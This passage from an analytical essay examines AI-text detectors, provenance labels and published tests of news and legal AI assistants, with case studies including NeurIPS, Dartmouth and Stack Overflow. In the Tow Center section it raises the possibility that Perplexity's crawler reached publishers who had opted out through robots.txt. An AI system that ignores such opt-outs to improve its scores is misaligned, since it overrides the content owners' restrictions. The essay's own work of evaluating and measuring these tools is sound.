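They give the example of two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential paper into a public chatbot, which most conferences forbid, but writes every word of the review personally. A detector that is given only the reviews will score the first as more likely to be AI-written, even though the second reviewer broke the rule. Detecting AI-written text more accurately would not solve the problem, because the rule is about sharing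 confidential papers.

Instead of "human" and "AI", Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose these hypotheses:

- H₀: the text came from a workflow that the rule permits for this role and task.
- H₁: the text came from a workflow that the rule prohibits.

A false positive is then an accusation against somebody who followed the rule, whether or not that person used AI. To estimate how often this happens, a conference should produce texts using permitted and forbidden workflows and run its procedure on them. The NeurIPS chairs' experiment with ten passages was a small version of this test, and a larger one could have shown which row of the table above was realistic. If a conference later changes its policy, it can relabel the same texts.

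The policy neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids some workflows, such as the translations in the chairs' experiment. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that if testers force these into one class, their labels don't support the resulting accuracy figure. No one can say whether a detector handled such a case correctly until the policy is clearer.

They also want conferences to report how much evidence they had. A tester might have only the text, or also a disclosure, records from approved tools, or an almost complete record of the work. With a full record, the tester may be able to check whether the forbidden act occurred instead of estimating it. With only a short text, the best answer may be that the evidence is insufficient. They would never let a report alone justify a sanction, and want the accused to be able to see it and respond.

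Their main numerical argument applies the effect of prevalence to broken rules. A conference receives 20,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 80 percent of violators and wrongly flags some share of everyone else:

| Authors who broke the rule | False positive rate | Violators flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 45% |
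| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 | 14% |

When only one author in a hundred breaks the rule, most flags are wrong even though the detector looks good by the usual measures.

This result assumes a false positive rate of at least 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 people in the second case, and 89 percent of its flags would be correct. A rate that low is plausible for Pangram on purely human writing, but much less certain on writing with permitted AI editing. Violations may also be far more common than 1 percent. If the NeurIPS thresholds wrongly caught 1 percent of rule-abiding papers, then at least 30 percent of submissions must have broken the rule, and about 98 percent of the flags were correct. The base-rate argument is therefore a strong objection to screening a mostly honest population, but a weaker objection to what NeurIPS did. A bigger problem for NeurIPS was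 that the chairs didn't know the false positive rate.

The proposal would take a lot of work. Somebody would have to write precise rules for each role, collect examples of each workflow and decide, before seeing any cases, how many false accusations are tolerable. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia concede that policies are ambiguous and that people hide their use of tools. Better evidence can also be intrusive, and they warn that logging reviewers' keystrokes would replace one failure with another. They accept that detecting origin remains useful for tasks such as finding spam and bots, and that it is the right task when a rule bans AI-generated content altogether.

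### The Dartmouth provost

Records of how somebody worked decided a prominent case at Dartmouth College in the same year. Santiago Schnell, the mathematical biologist who wrote *Who Wrote This?*, was the college's provost, its chief academic officer. In August 2026 he published a column in The Washington Post about AI cheating at universities. Later that month, the news outlet Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest articles in major newspapers and found that 50, including Schnell's, appeared to be AI-written, according to The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026).

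The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then checked more of Schnell's work. Its *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reported a median score of 96 percent for the pieces Schnell had published that year, and gave Semafor's score for the column as 100 percent. Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026) put the column's score at 80 percent or more. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reported that Schnell's writing from before ChatGPT's release was classified as human.

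Some people suspected that Pangram might be biased against Schnell, who grew up in Venezuela and is not a native speaker of English. If his natural style had caused the high scores, his older texts should have scored high too. It is much more likely that AI had changed his writing.

The scores could not show how AI was used. Schnell said that he developed the ideas, prepared drafts and used AI for language, clarity and organization. A 96 percent score fits that account, since the human-drafted, AI-polished article in *Nature*'s test got the same score. It would also fit a paper written almost entirely by a model.

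Schnell makes the general argument in *Who Wrote This?*, which he wrote that September with help from AI models and a detailed account of what they did. Schnell separates four questions that people tend to run together:

1. Does the text resemble what a model produces?
2. Did a process involving a model produce it?
3. What did this particular person do?
4. Did that break a rule?

Each step needs evidence that the previous one doesn't supply. Connecting a text to a particular person, which Schnell calls authentication, is a different task from classifying it. A student may have written an essay themselves and still have used forbidden help.

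The paper also gives a mathematical limit for the second step. Suppose every text comes from either a human or an AI source, both equally likely, and a perfect detector knows exactly how probable each text is under each source. Its average error is still

Smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sources are. It is 0 if they produce the same texts with the same probabilities and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.9, for example, even the best detector is wrong 5 percent of the time. Schnell concludes that complete certainty about a text would require that no human could have written it.

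The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that real detectors make many mistakes. Long passages may differ so much between the sources that TV is very close to 1, and Pangram's results on purely human and purely AI-written texts suggest that it often is. A college also doesn't need complete certainty before it acts. Schnell had a personal stake in the question, but readers can check the argument without trusting its author. The distinction between the four questions is more important, because it would still matter even if a detector never made an error about origin.

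Schnell recommends collecting better evidence, such as drafts, notes or an oral explanation, when a text alone can't answer the question. The faculty-led committee that Dartmouth's president appointed in September took a similar approach when it reviewed Schnell's own AI use. It inspected logs from the college's account with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, along with his emails and the publishers' rules. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) states that the committee used neither Pangram nor any other AI tool to determine whether he had used AI.

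The most detailed finding concerns an article on chemical kinetics in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*. The logs show that Schnell asked Claude to correct the manuscript files, produce figures and look for scientific problems. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to make substantial edits to the manuscript after reviewers asked for major revisions. The journal required authors to disclose such use, and he had not.

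Schnell told the president that he had relied on instructions from before 2025 and that the newer ones required disclosure only for substantive edits, translation or developing a paper with AI. He thought his use didn't require disclosure, but conceded that it would have been best to disclose it. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. In October he wrote to the journal about his use of ChatGPT but did not mention Claude.

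The main claims about Schnell therefore rest on different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| His recent publications resemble AI text | Pangram scores |
| He used AI for the newspaper column | His own statement that he used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments |
| He broke the journal's disclosure rule | Claude logs, emails and the publisher's policies |
| He broke the newspaper's disclosure rule | The newspaper's policy and the lack of a disclosure, together with his use of AI |
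| He was not forthcoming about his AI use | The committee's findings, which also note that he withheld logs from his personal AI accounts |

Only the first claim depends on the detector, but its scores led journalists and then the college to look for the rest. Without the scores, there might never have been an investigation. A fallible detector is suited to this kind of use, provided that the people who follow up are willing to accept that they may find nothing.

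Schnell resigned on October 28, less than two weeks before a planned no-confidence vote. Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) says the decision was his own. The committee had found that he fell short of three of the college's codes of conduct, but it was not acting under the complaint procedures and recommended no discipline.

Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, argues that the college made Schnell a scapegoat for using AI as an editor, and that this is very different from outsourcing one's thinking. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who takes the Pangram scores as proof that the ideas weren't his, but a weaker reply to the finding about the journal, because an author who did all the thinking may still have to disclose substantial editing by AI.

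The findings also don't show how often Schnell broke such rules. He had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth, and the committee focused on those with a clear policy, records of his AI use and a missing or incomplete disclosure. It found two violations, but because it had selected pieces where violations would be easy to establish, nobody can infer a rate for the rest.

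## Treating AI origin as a sign of falsehood: Stack Overflow's ban and content labels

The NeurIPS chairs restricted AI writing partly because they wanted people to take responsibility for their papers. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the volunteer moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with it because they were often wrong. "The average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low," they wrote in a post quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The answers also looked convincing, and the moderators wanted to slow the rise in their number, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.

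The moderators justified the ban with concerns about correctness, but to enforce it they had to judge whether ChatGPT had written an answer. The ban therefore covered correct answers from ChatGPT but not wrong answers written by people.

### The dispute over false accusations

Stack Overflow is one of 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. A company owns the network, and unpaid moderators elected by users do much of the daily work. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that after the ban, the decision on AI answers passed to the volunteers who run each site.

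On May 29, 2023, the company privately told all moderators to stop suspending people for AI-generated content, in a message it later published (Stack Exchange, 2023). AI detectors the company had run on posts from before ChatGPT's release classified 32 percent of them as AI-written, give or take 6 points. The figure fell to about 12 percent when two detectors had to agree and rose to around 50 percent when a flag from either was enough.

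The company misinterpreted the last figure when it wrote that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human. All the posts in its test were human, so the 50 percent is a false positive rate. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI posts are, which the test could not measure.

The company also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their activity would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. It attributed the difference to the detectors' bias against non-native English. A commenter replied that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries. Both explanations fit the data, because the company didn't know which of the suspended users had used ChatGPT.

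From then on, moderators could accept as proof of AI use only a user's admission or an obvious leftover, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, but had to give poor quality as the reason. This would have brought enforcement closer to the ban's original purpose, but somebody had to assess the answers.

Many moderators went on strike on June 5. In an open letter quoted by DevClass, they complained that they could no longer remove AI answers "outside of exceedingly narrow circumstances" and that the company had not properly consulted them. They feared that wrong answers and plagiarism would spread. They also had a good objection to the evidence, since the 32 percent error rate was for detectors, not moderators. One Stack Overflow moderator said the site's moderators had realized within weeks that detectors were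 unreliable and had hardly used them, if at all.

Philippe, the staff member who had written the policy, released more data in *GPT on the platform*. Among people who posted more than two answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from 0.4 to 6.6 percent once moderators could suspend for a first offense. The company inferred that many suspensions were mistakes. But the same rise would have occurred if about 6 percent of these people had started posting ChatGPT's answers.

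The company's second piece of evidence, somewhat better than the first, came from the drafts it saves as people type. It treated large pasted blocks of text as a sign of AI use. Pasting had returned to its earlier level by about May, while suspensions had fallen more slowly. But people also paste answers from their own text editors, and someone hiding AI use can retype the text. Neither side had measured how often moderators were wrong.

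Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 users, moderators and employees for *AI Didn't Start the Fire*. They found that the AI policy set off the strike after years of resentment over decisions the company had made without involving its users. One former moderator thought the same dispute in 2015 would not have led to a strike.

The two sides reached an agreement in August 2023. Stack Exchange withdrew the policy, and Philippe apologized to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Under the interim rules, moderators could act on one "strong" sign of AI writing or several "weak" ones. The list of signs stayed secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would have helped people avoid detection. The company also began developing a test of how well moderators recognize AI text, a measurement the dispute had lacked.

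Stack Overflow's help page *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* bans any content that a generative AI tool has written "in part or in whole". The page is undated but recent enough to mention Google Gemini. Moderators will probably delete such content and may suspend repeat offenders. The page gives three reasons for the ban: people who ask questions expect a human to have written and checked the answer, they could have asked an AI tool themselves, and such tools don't cite their sources well enough. The second reason would apply even to a model that was never wrong.

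### When origin is a fair proxy for correctness

Suppose a site receives 1,000 answers, of which AI wrote 200, and people get 20 percent of their answers wrong. A ban that removes every AI answer and nothing else would have these effects:

| AI answers that are wrong | Wrong answers removed | Right answers removed | Share wrong before the ban | Share wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 28% | 20% |
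| 20% | 40 | 160 | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 17% | 20% |

In the first case the ban makes the site more reliable, although it leaves the 160 wrong answers that people wrote. In the second, knowing that AI wrote an answer tells a moderator nothing about whether it is right. In the third, the ban makes the remaining answers less reliable on average. If q is the share of answers that AI wrote, a its error rate and h the human error rate, then

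Reduction in the share of wrong answers = q × (a − h)

Stack Overflow's ban helps only if AI answers are wrong more often than human ones. A small difference isn't enough, because the ban also removes correct answers to questions that people might have left unanswered. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, deleting an AI answer that no human answer would replace makes sense only if more than half of AI answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 20 percent.

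The difference also has to last, because the moderators' reason concerned one model in 2022 but the rule covers later models too. To check whether the reason still holds, a site could have experts grade a random sample of human and AI answers without knowing which is which. The sample should come from answers people post, because users who run the code first will discard many of the model's failures, while users who don't understand the question won't.

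Mistakes about who wrote an answer make AI origin an even weaker sign that the answer is wrong. Suppose AI answers are wrong 60 percent of the time, and moderators rely on a detector that flags 90 percent of AI answers and 32 percent of human ones. Only about 37 percent of the 436 answers they deleted would be wrong, which is not much better than the 28 percent they would get by deleting answers at random.

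If the difference in error rates is smaller, the best argument for the ban is that somebody with a chatbot can post many answers in the time an expert takes to check one. Moderators also can't be experts on every topic. One on the Stack Exchange network mentioned a few AI posts without knowing "if the answer was actually correct". A rule about origin can protect the people who check answers, even if many of the answers it removes are right.

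It is hard to say whether the ban made Stack Overflow's answers more correct. *Unraveling the Impact* compares the site with Reddit before and after the ban and finds that people wrote answers differently afterwards. But it measures language and votes, and people may vote for an answer because it is clear or early as well as because it is right.

### What readers infer from an "AI-generated" label

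A reader who sees the label "AI-generated" on a post learns its origin and may also draw a conclusion about its truth. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this in two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, they varied whether all, half or none of the AI-generated headlines carried the label.

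The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether humans or AI had written them. People took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. Trusting every labeled headline a little less leads people to believe fewer false headlines but also fewer true ones, which doesn't in itself make them better at telling the two apart.

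People reacted similarly before ChatGPT. Boston University's *Do People Believe Generative AI?* describes two experiments in which 4,034 Americans read real news items that fact-checkers had found completely true or completely false. Participants believed the items less when they thought an AI reporter had written them.

In *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) advised policymakers that labels can have different purposes. A process label tells viewers how content was made, and a harm label warns that it may mislead them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of several labels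 below the image.

The researchers measured belief in the post's main claims in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The table shows some of the changes relative to an unlabeled post:

| Experiment | Label's message | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Generated using artificial intelligence | −0.14 |
| First | Reviewed by independent fact-checkers (headed "False") | −0.23 |
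| First | Altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| Second | Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| Second | Generated using artificial intelligence, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. A change of −0.14 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The difference between the AI label and the "False" label could be due to chance. The AI label alone had no clear effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post, while the other labels in the first experiment made people less likely to say they would.

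All the images were misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. A label that made people doubt everything would have scored very well. The results therefore don't show how the same labels would affect belief in a true post with an AI-generated illustration.

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked people how much each label had helped them judge whether the content was true. In the second experiment, people rated the plain AI label as more helpful than the plain warning that the image could mislead them. They apparently treated information about origin as information about truth, which is quite reasonable for a fake photograph of an event, because a photograph is evidence of what happened only if a camera took it.

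A written argument is different, because readers can judge the reasons themselves. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that it made no difference whether a label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief in them doesn't explain the result.

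However, the difference between pictures and arguments can't explain everything. In the two experiments in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about the images' origin but not about their truthfulness.

The Debrief describes an experiment with over 400 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which an AI label made false posts about science seem more credible and correct ones less credible. If that held generally, the label would make readers worse at telling true from false. But the experiment is weak evidence about labels in general, because it is a single, fairly small study and its result for false posts is the opposite of what Altay and Gilardi found with headlines.

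### What content credentials attest

A platform needs some evidence of origin, such as a record attached to the file, before it can apply a label. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a technical standard for these records, which are called Content Credentials.

A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator can create a signed record of a file's history. The record can state which device or program produced the file, what edits somebody made and whether an AI model generated it. It also includes a hash, a short code that would change if the content changed. The device or program signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the viewer knows whose key signed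 the record and that nobody has altered the signed content since.

The check doesn't establish that the statements are true, so their value depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. It also doesn't establish that the content is true. A camera can sign a real photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Someone can also post a properly signed photograph of an old flood and claim it shows one from this week. A diagram of the heart may be accurate even if it carries a record of AI origin.

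A missing credential is weak evidence of anything. Many files never had one, and a screenshot or an upload can remove it.

### Origin as information in its own right

People may want to know where a text came from even if that tells them nothing about whether it is true. A programmer who has already asked a chatbot may want a person's experience instead. The reader of a personal essay may care whether its author lived through the events, and a linguist collecting human writing has to exclude AI text even if it is accurate.

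A label for these purposes should tell people correctly where content came from, but it need not make them believe the content less. The labels in the experiments did fairly well by this standard. People in the Wittenberg experiments said the AI labels helped them understand how an image was made. Political messages in the Gallegos experiment were just as persuasive with a label, which is disappointing only if the label was meant to protect people from propaganda rather than inform them about authorship.

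Wrong labels do damage, though. *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people see less human involvement even in images that AI had not generated, so a photographer whose work is labeled by mistake may lose credit. A correct label can also mislead readers if they take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. They will then misjudge an article that a journalist researched and a model only polished. A more specific label, such as "written by a reporter, edited with AI", should reduce that problem.

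Labeling only some AI content may also lead people to assume that unlabeled content is authentic. Wittenberg and colleagues warn of this but did not test it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the related concern that people will confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the information beside it.

Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should indicate whether a technical change matters to the audience instead of only describing the change. Such labels would be more useful, but a credential or a detector can't determine whether a change matters. Before a platform can warn people that an image misrepresents an event, someone has to find out what happened.

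## Whether an answer is true or only sourced: tests of news and legal assistants

Finding out what happened takes work, so people who read an AI assistant's answer often settle for a quicker check, whether it comes with a source. Many assistants search the web or a database before they answer. Software retrieves documents that seem relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them, usually with links. An answer is *grounded* if the source it cites supports what it says, and *correct* if what it says is true. Either can occur without the other:

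| | The cited source supports it | The cited source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The US Constitution protects same-sex marriage", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that decided this | The same statement, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
| False | A candidate's lead in a new poll, citing a website that lists the poll, which the pollster made up | "A lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan", citing *Robers v. U.S.*, which held the opposite |

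The legal examples come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools. The poll was published by Wedgewood Polls, a firm that admitted in October 2026 that it had been fabricating survey data. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that monitors chatbots' answers about elections, found 869 answers that quoted the firm's numbers. Of these, 797 cited at least one of eight websites that collect polls.

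Someone who checked those answers against the cited pages would probably have passed most of them. A fact-checker who looked for independent confirmation a week earlier would probably have passed most of them too, because several major poll aggregators had accepted the numbers. Reference labels for truth are also limited by what people know when they write them.

### Finding the article behind a quotation

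In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of how well eight AI search tools identify news articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the method. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied one excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, date and web address. They had chosen excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for a conventional search engine.

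An answer was labeled "correct" if the tool had found the right article, publisher and address, "partially incorrect" if some of these were right and others wrong, and "completely incorrect" if all were wrong or missing. Incomplete answers and refusals had their own labels. Together, the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with individual rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

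A bad link alone made an answer partially incorrect under these rules. Grok 3 often identified an article but made up its URL, and 154 of its citations led to error pages. That is a serious fault in a search tool, but a broken link doesn't misinform readers about the news.

None of the queries asked about the news itself, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of how often these tools get the news wrong. It isn't quite a measure of groundedness either, because the tools were given words from an article and had to find the article, whereas a search tool normally finds an article and writes an answer from it. A tool could do badly at this task and still correctly cite a page it has just read. The researchers acknowledged that their design may not reflect how people typically use the tools.

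Press accounts were less careful. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, specified that the figure was about citing news, but its title calls the errors confident. The 60 percent counts every incorrect answer, including those in which the tool expressed doubt, so it can't be the rate of confident errors. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reported that the tools "often provide wrong answers and make up article citations", as if these were two findings, but the researchers had asked only for citations, so the wrong answers were the wrong citations.

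In one part of the test, a correct answer might be a sign of misconduct. Some publishers use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The researchers expected the tools to decline queries about those publishers, but Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts it should not have had access to. This doesn't prove that its crawler ignored the file, since other pages may have quoted the articles. But a company whose crawler did ignore the file could raise its correctness score by breaking the publishers' rules.

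### The 45 percent figure for news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC did ask questions about the news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers by several criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, whether the assistant distinguished opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context. The first figure below comes from a summary by the security association ASIS, and the others from a press release by the EBU (2025):

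| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant problem with sourcing | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The best figure for how often the assistants are wrong is 20 percent, the share of answers with a major inaccuracy. Another 25 percent had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy, which is more than half of the 45 percent with any significant problem. The rates for sourcing and accuracy problems, 31 and 20 percent, add up to 51 percent, so at least 6 percent of the answers had both. Because 31 percent had a sourcing problem, at most 14 percent can have failed only on the remaining criteria, such as context.

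Even the 20 percent figure leaves out minor inaccuracies, and it may leave out some false statements about sources. If an assistant says the BBC reported a story that the BBC never ran, the attribution is false even if the story is true. The EBU and BBC were particularly worried about assistants attributing incorrect claims to a publisher, which misinforms readers and damages the publisher's reputation.

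Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent, while the other three assistants were all below 25 percent. At most 4 percent of Gemini's answers therefore had a significant problem but no significant sourcing problem. Because the 76 percent almost entirely reflects sourcing, it can't be used to tell whether Gemini got more facts wrong than the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent on the combined measure, so including Gemini raised the overall figure by about 10 points.

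Some coverage presented the combined figure as a rate of factual errors. One headline read *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds* (Tsimitakis, 2025) reported that 45 percent of the answers had "accuracy issues" and 20 percent were "completely unreliable". Both numbers are real, but the wording makes the problems sound more severe than those the study counted. An answer with a missing attribution may contain no false statement, and one with a major inaccuracy may be right about everything else.

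Changes in the combined figure are also hard to interpret. For questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 percent in the later one, ASIS reports. That is a clear improvement, but the totals don't show whether the assistants got better at stating facts correctly or at linking to sources.

In a larger test in 2026, the company Forum AI put 3,136 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error. So more than half of the election answers failed without containing a factual error. The newsletter Anchor Change nevertheless wrote in the headline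 of *Voters are using AI to fact-check* that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time", although the article's opening paragraph lists the different faults correctly.

One of those faults was citing a foreign outlet under state control. For instance, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. Such an answer would fail even if it were true and the article supported it. That is a reasonable criterion for people who worry about propaganda, but it concerns the quality of the source rather than correctness or groundedness.

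The rise from 20 to 36 percent does not show that assistants became less accurate between 2025 and 2026. Forum AI's figure covers only questions about elections, and it counts any factual error, not just major ones. The graders differed too. Forum AI calls the answers "expert-judged" in *Introducing NewsBench*, but explains that its benchmark uses the company's own technology to assess how experts would evaluate them.

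### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Lawyers need both a true statement of the law and an authority they can cite for it. Several got into trouble for submitting court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant companies in American legal research, then sold AI tools that retrieve documents from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

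Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, checked these claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before running the test, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing questions the tools had already failed. Legally trained graders first decided whether each answer was correct, and judged groundedness only for the correct ones:

| Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
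|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded: valid references support the key claims | Accurate |
| Correct | Ungrounded: no references for the key claims | Incomplete |
| Correct | Misgrounded: the references don't support the claims or don't apply | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect: contains any false information | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal, or an irrelevant answer | Not judged | Incomplete |

"Accurate" is therefore a stricter label than "true", and "hallucinated" is a broader one than "false". The results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

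| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and Practical Law. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third column only because it so often gave no usable answer. When it did give one, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw's tool.

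Some of the Westlaw answers counted in the 33 percent may have stated the law correctly but cited the wrong case, so the figure doesn't measure how often Westlaw misstated the law. Errors about the law and errors about the source are harder to separate here than in news, because much of the law consists of what courts have held. An answer that reverses the holding in *Robers* misrepresents both the case and the law.

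A sourced answer can still be false. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with a legal standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It took the standard from a case that no court had overturned, but that case was describing an older one that the Supreme Court had overruled. The link worked and the source contained the standard. The grading scheme records such an answer in the same way as one with no support, so a developer can't tell from the hallucination rates how often a tool faithfully repeated outdated law.

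Much of the disagreement with the companies came from the word "hallucination". LexisNexis promised only that its *linked citations* were free of hallucinations, which can be true if every link opens a real document. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that by this standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and never hallucinate. A customer could easily take LexisNexis's promise to mean that the source supports the answer, or even that the answer is true.

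### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't designed for. That tool searches how-to articles, not court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also described the comparison with LexisNexis as unfair.

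The objection was sound, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the results came out. The researchers ran the same questions on the tool in late May and rechecked every answer they had labeled a hallucination, but the recheck changed almost nothing. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool, which was supposed to be the right product for the job, hallucinated nearly twice as often as its competitor.

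In a reply published by Thomson Reuters, Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, wrote that the company's own tests had found an accuracy of about 90 percent. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had resolved their disagreements. Dahn suggested the researchers had included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

That can explain only part of the gap, at least if Dahn meant the most artificial questions. Of the 202 questions, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion. Even if Westlaw had failed all 52, its 42 percent overall would mean about 57 percent on the other 150, still far below 90. In fact, the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, so leaving those out would not raise Westlaw's score much.

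A difference in how the two sides define accuracy may matter more. Dahn doesn't explain what counted as accurate in the company's tests. If its graders accepted any answer with the right legal conclusion, whatever it cited, the same answers would score higher in the company's tests than in Stanford's. Both sides could then be honestly reporting measurements of different properties, and a lawyer comparing 42 with 90 percent would learn little about the product or its customers' questions.

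Length also affects the comparison between tools. One false statement makes a whole answer incorrect, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made errors at random at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17 percent would rise to this at Westlaw's length:

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 26%

Westlaw's actual rate was 33 percent, so by this rough calculation answer length explains about half of the difference. The rate per answer matters to a user who must rely on the whole answer, but finding out which tool writes more reliable sentences requires the rate per claim.

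The labels seem fairly reliable. A fourth rater, who had only the written instructions, independently labeled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85 percent of them. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, though LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) still recommended the study to lawyers two years later. The study's rates are good evidence about the tools of spring 2024, but they have become outdated much more than its method of grading answers.

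### Wrong, outdated or incomplete voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots with questions about how, when and where to vote. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of answers to such questions in an October sample were "outdated or inaccurate". The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

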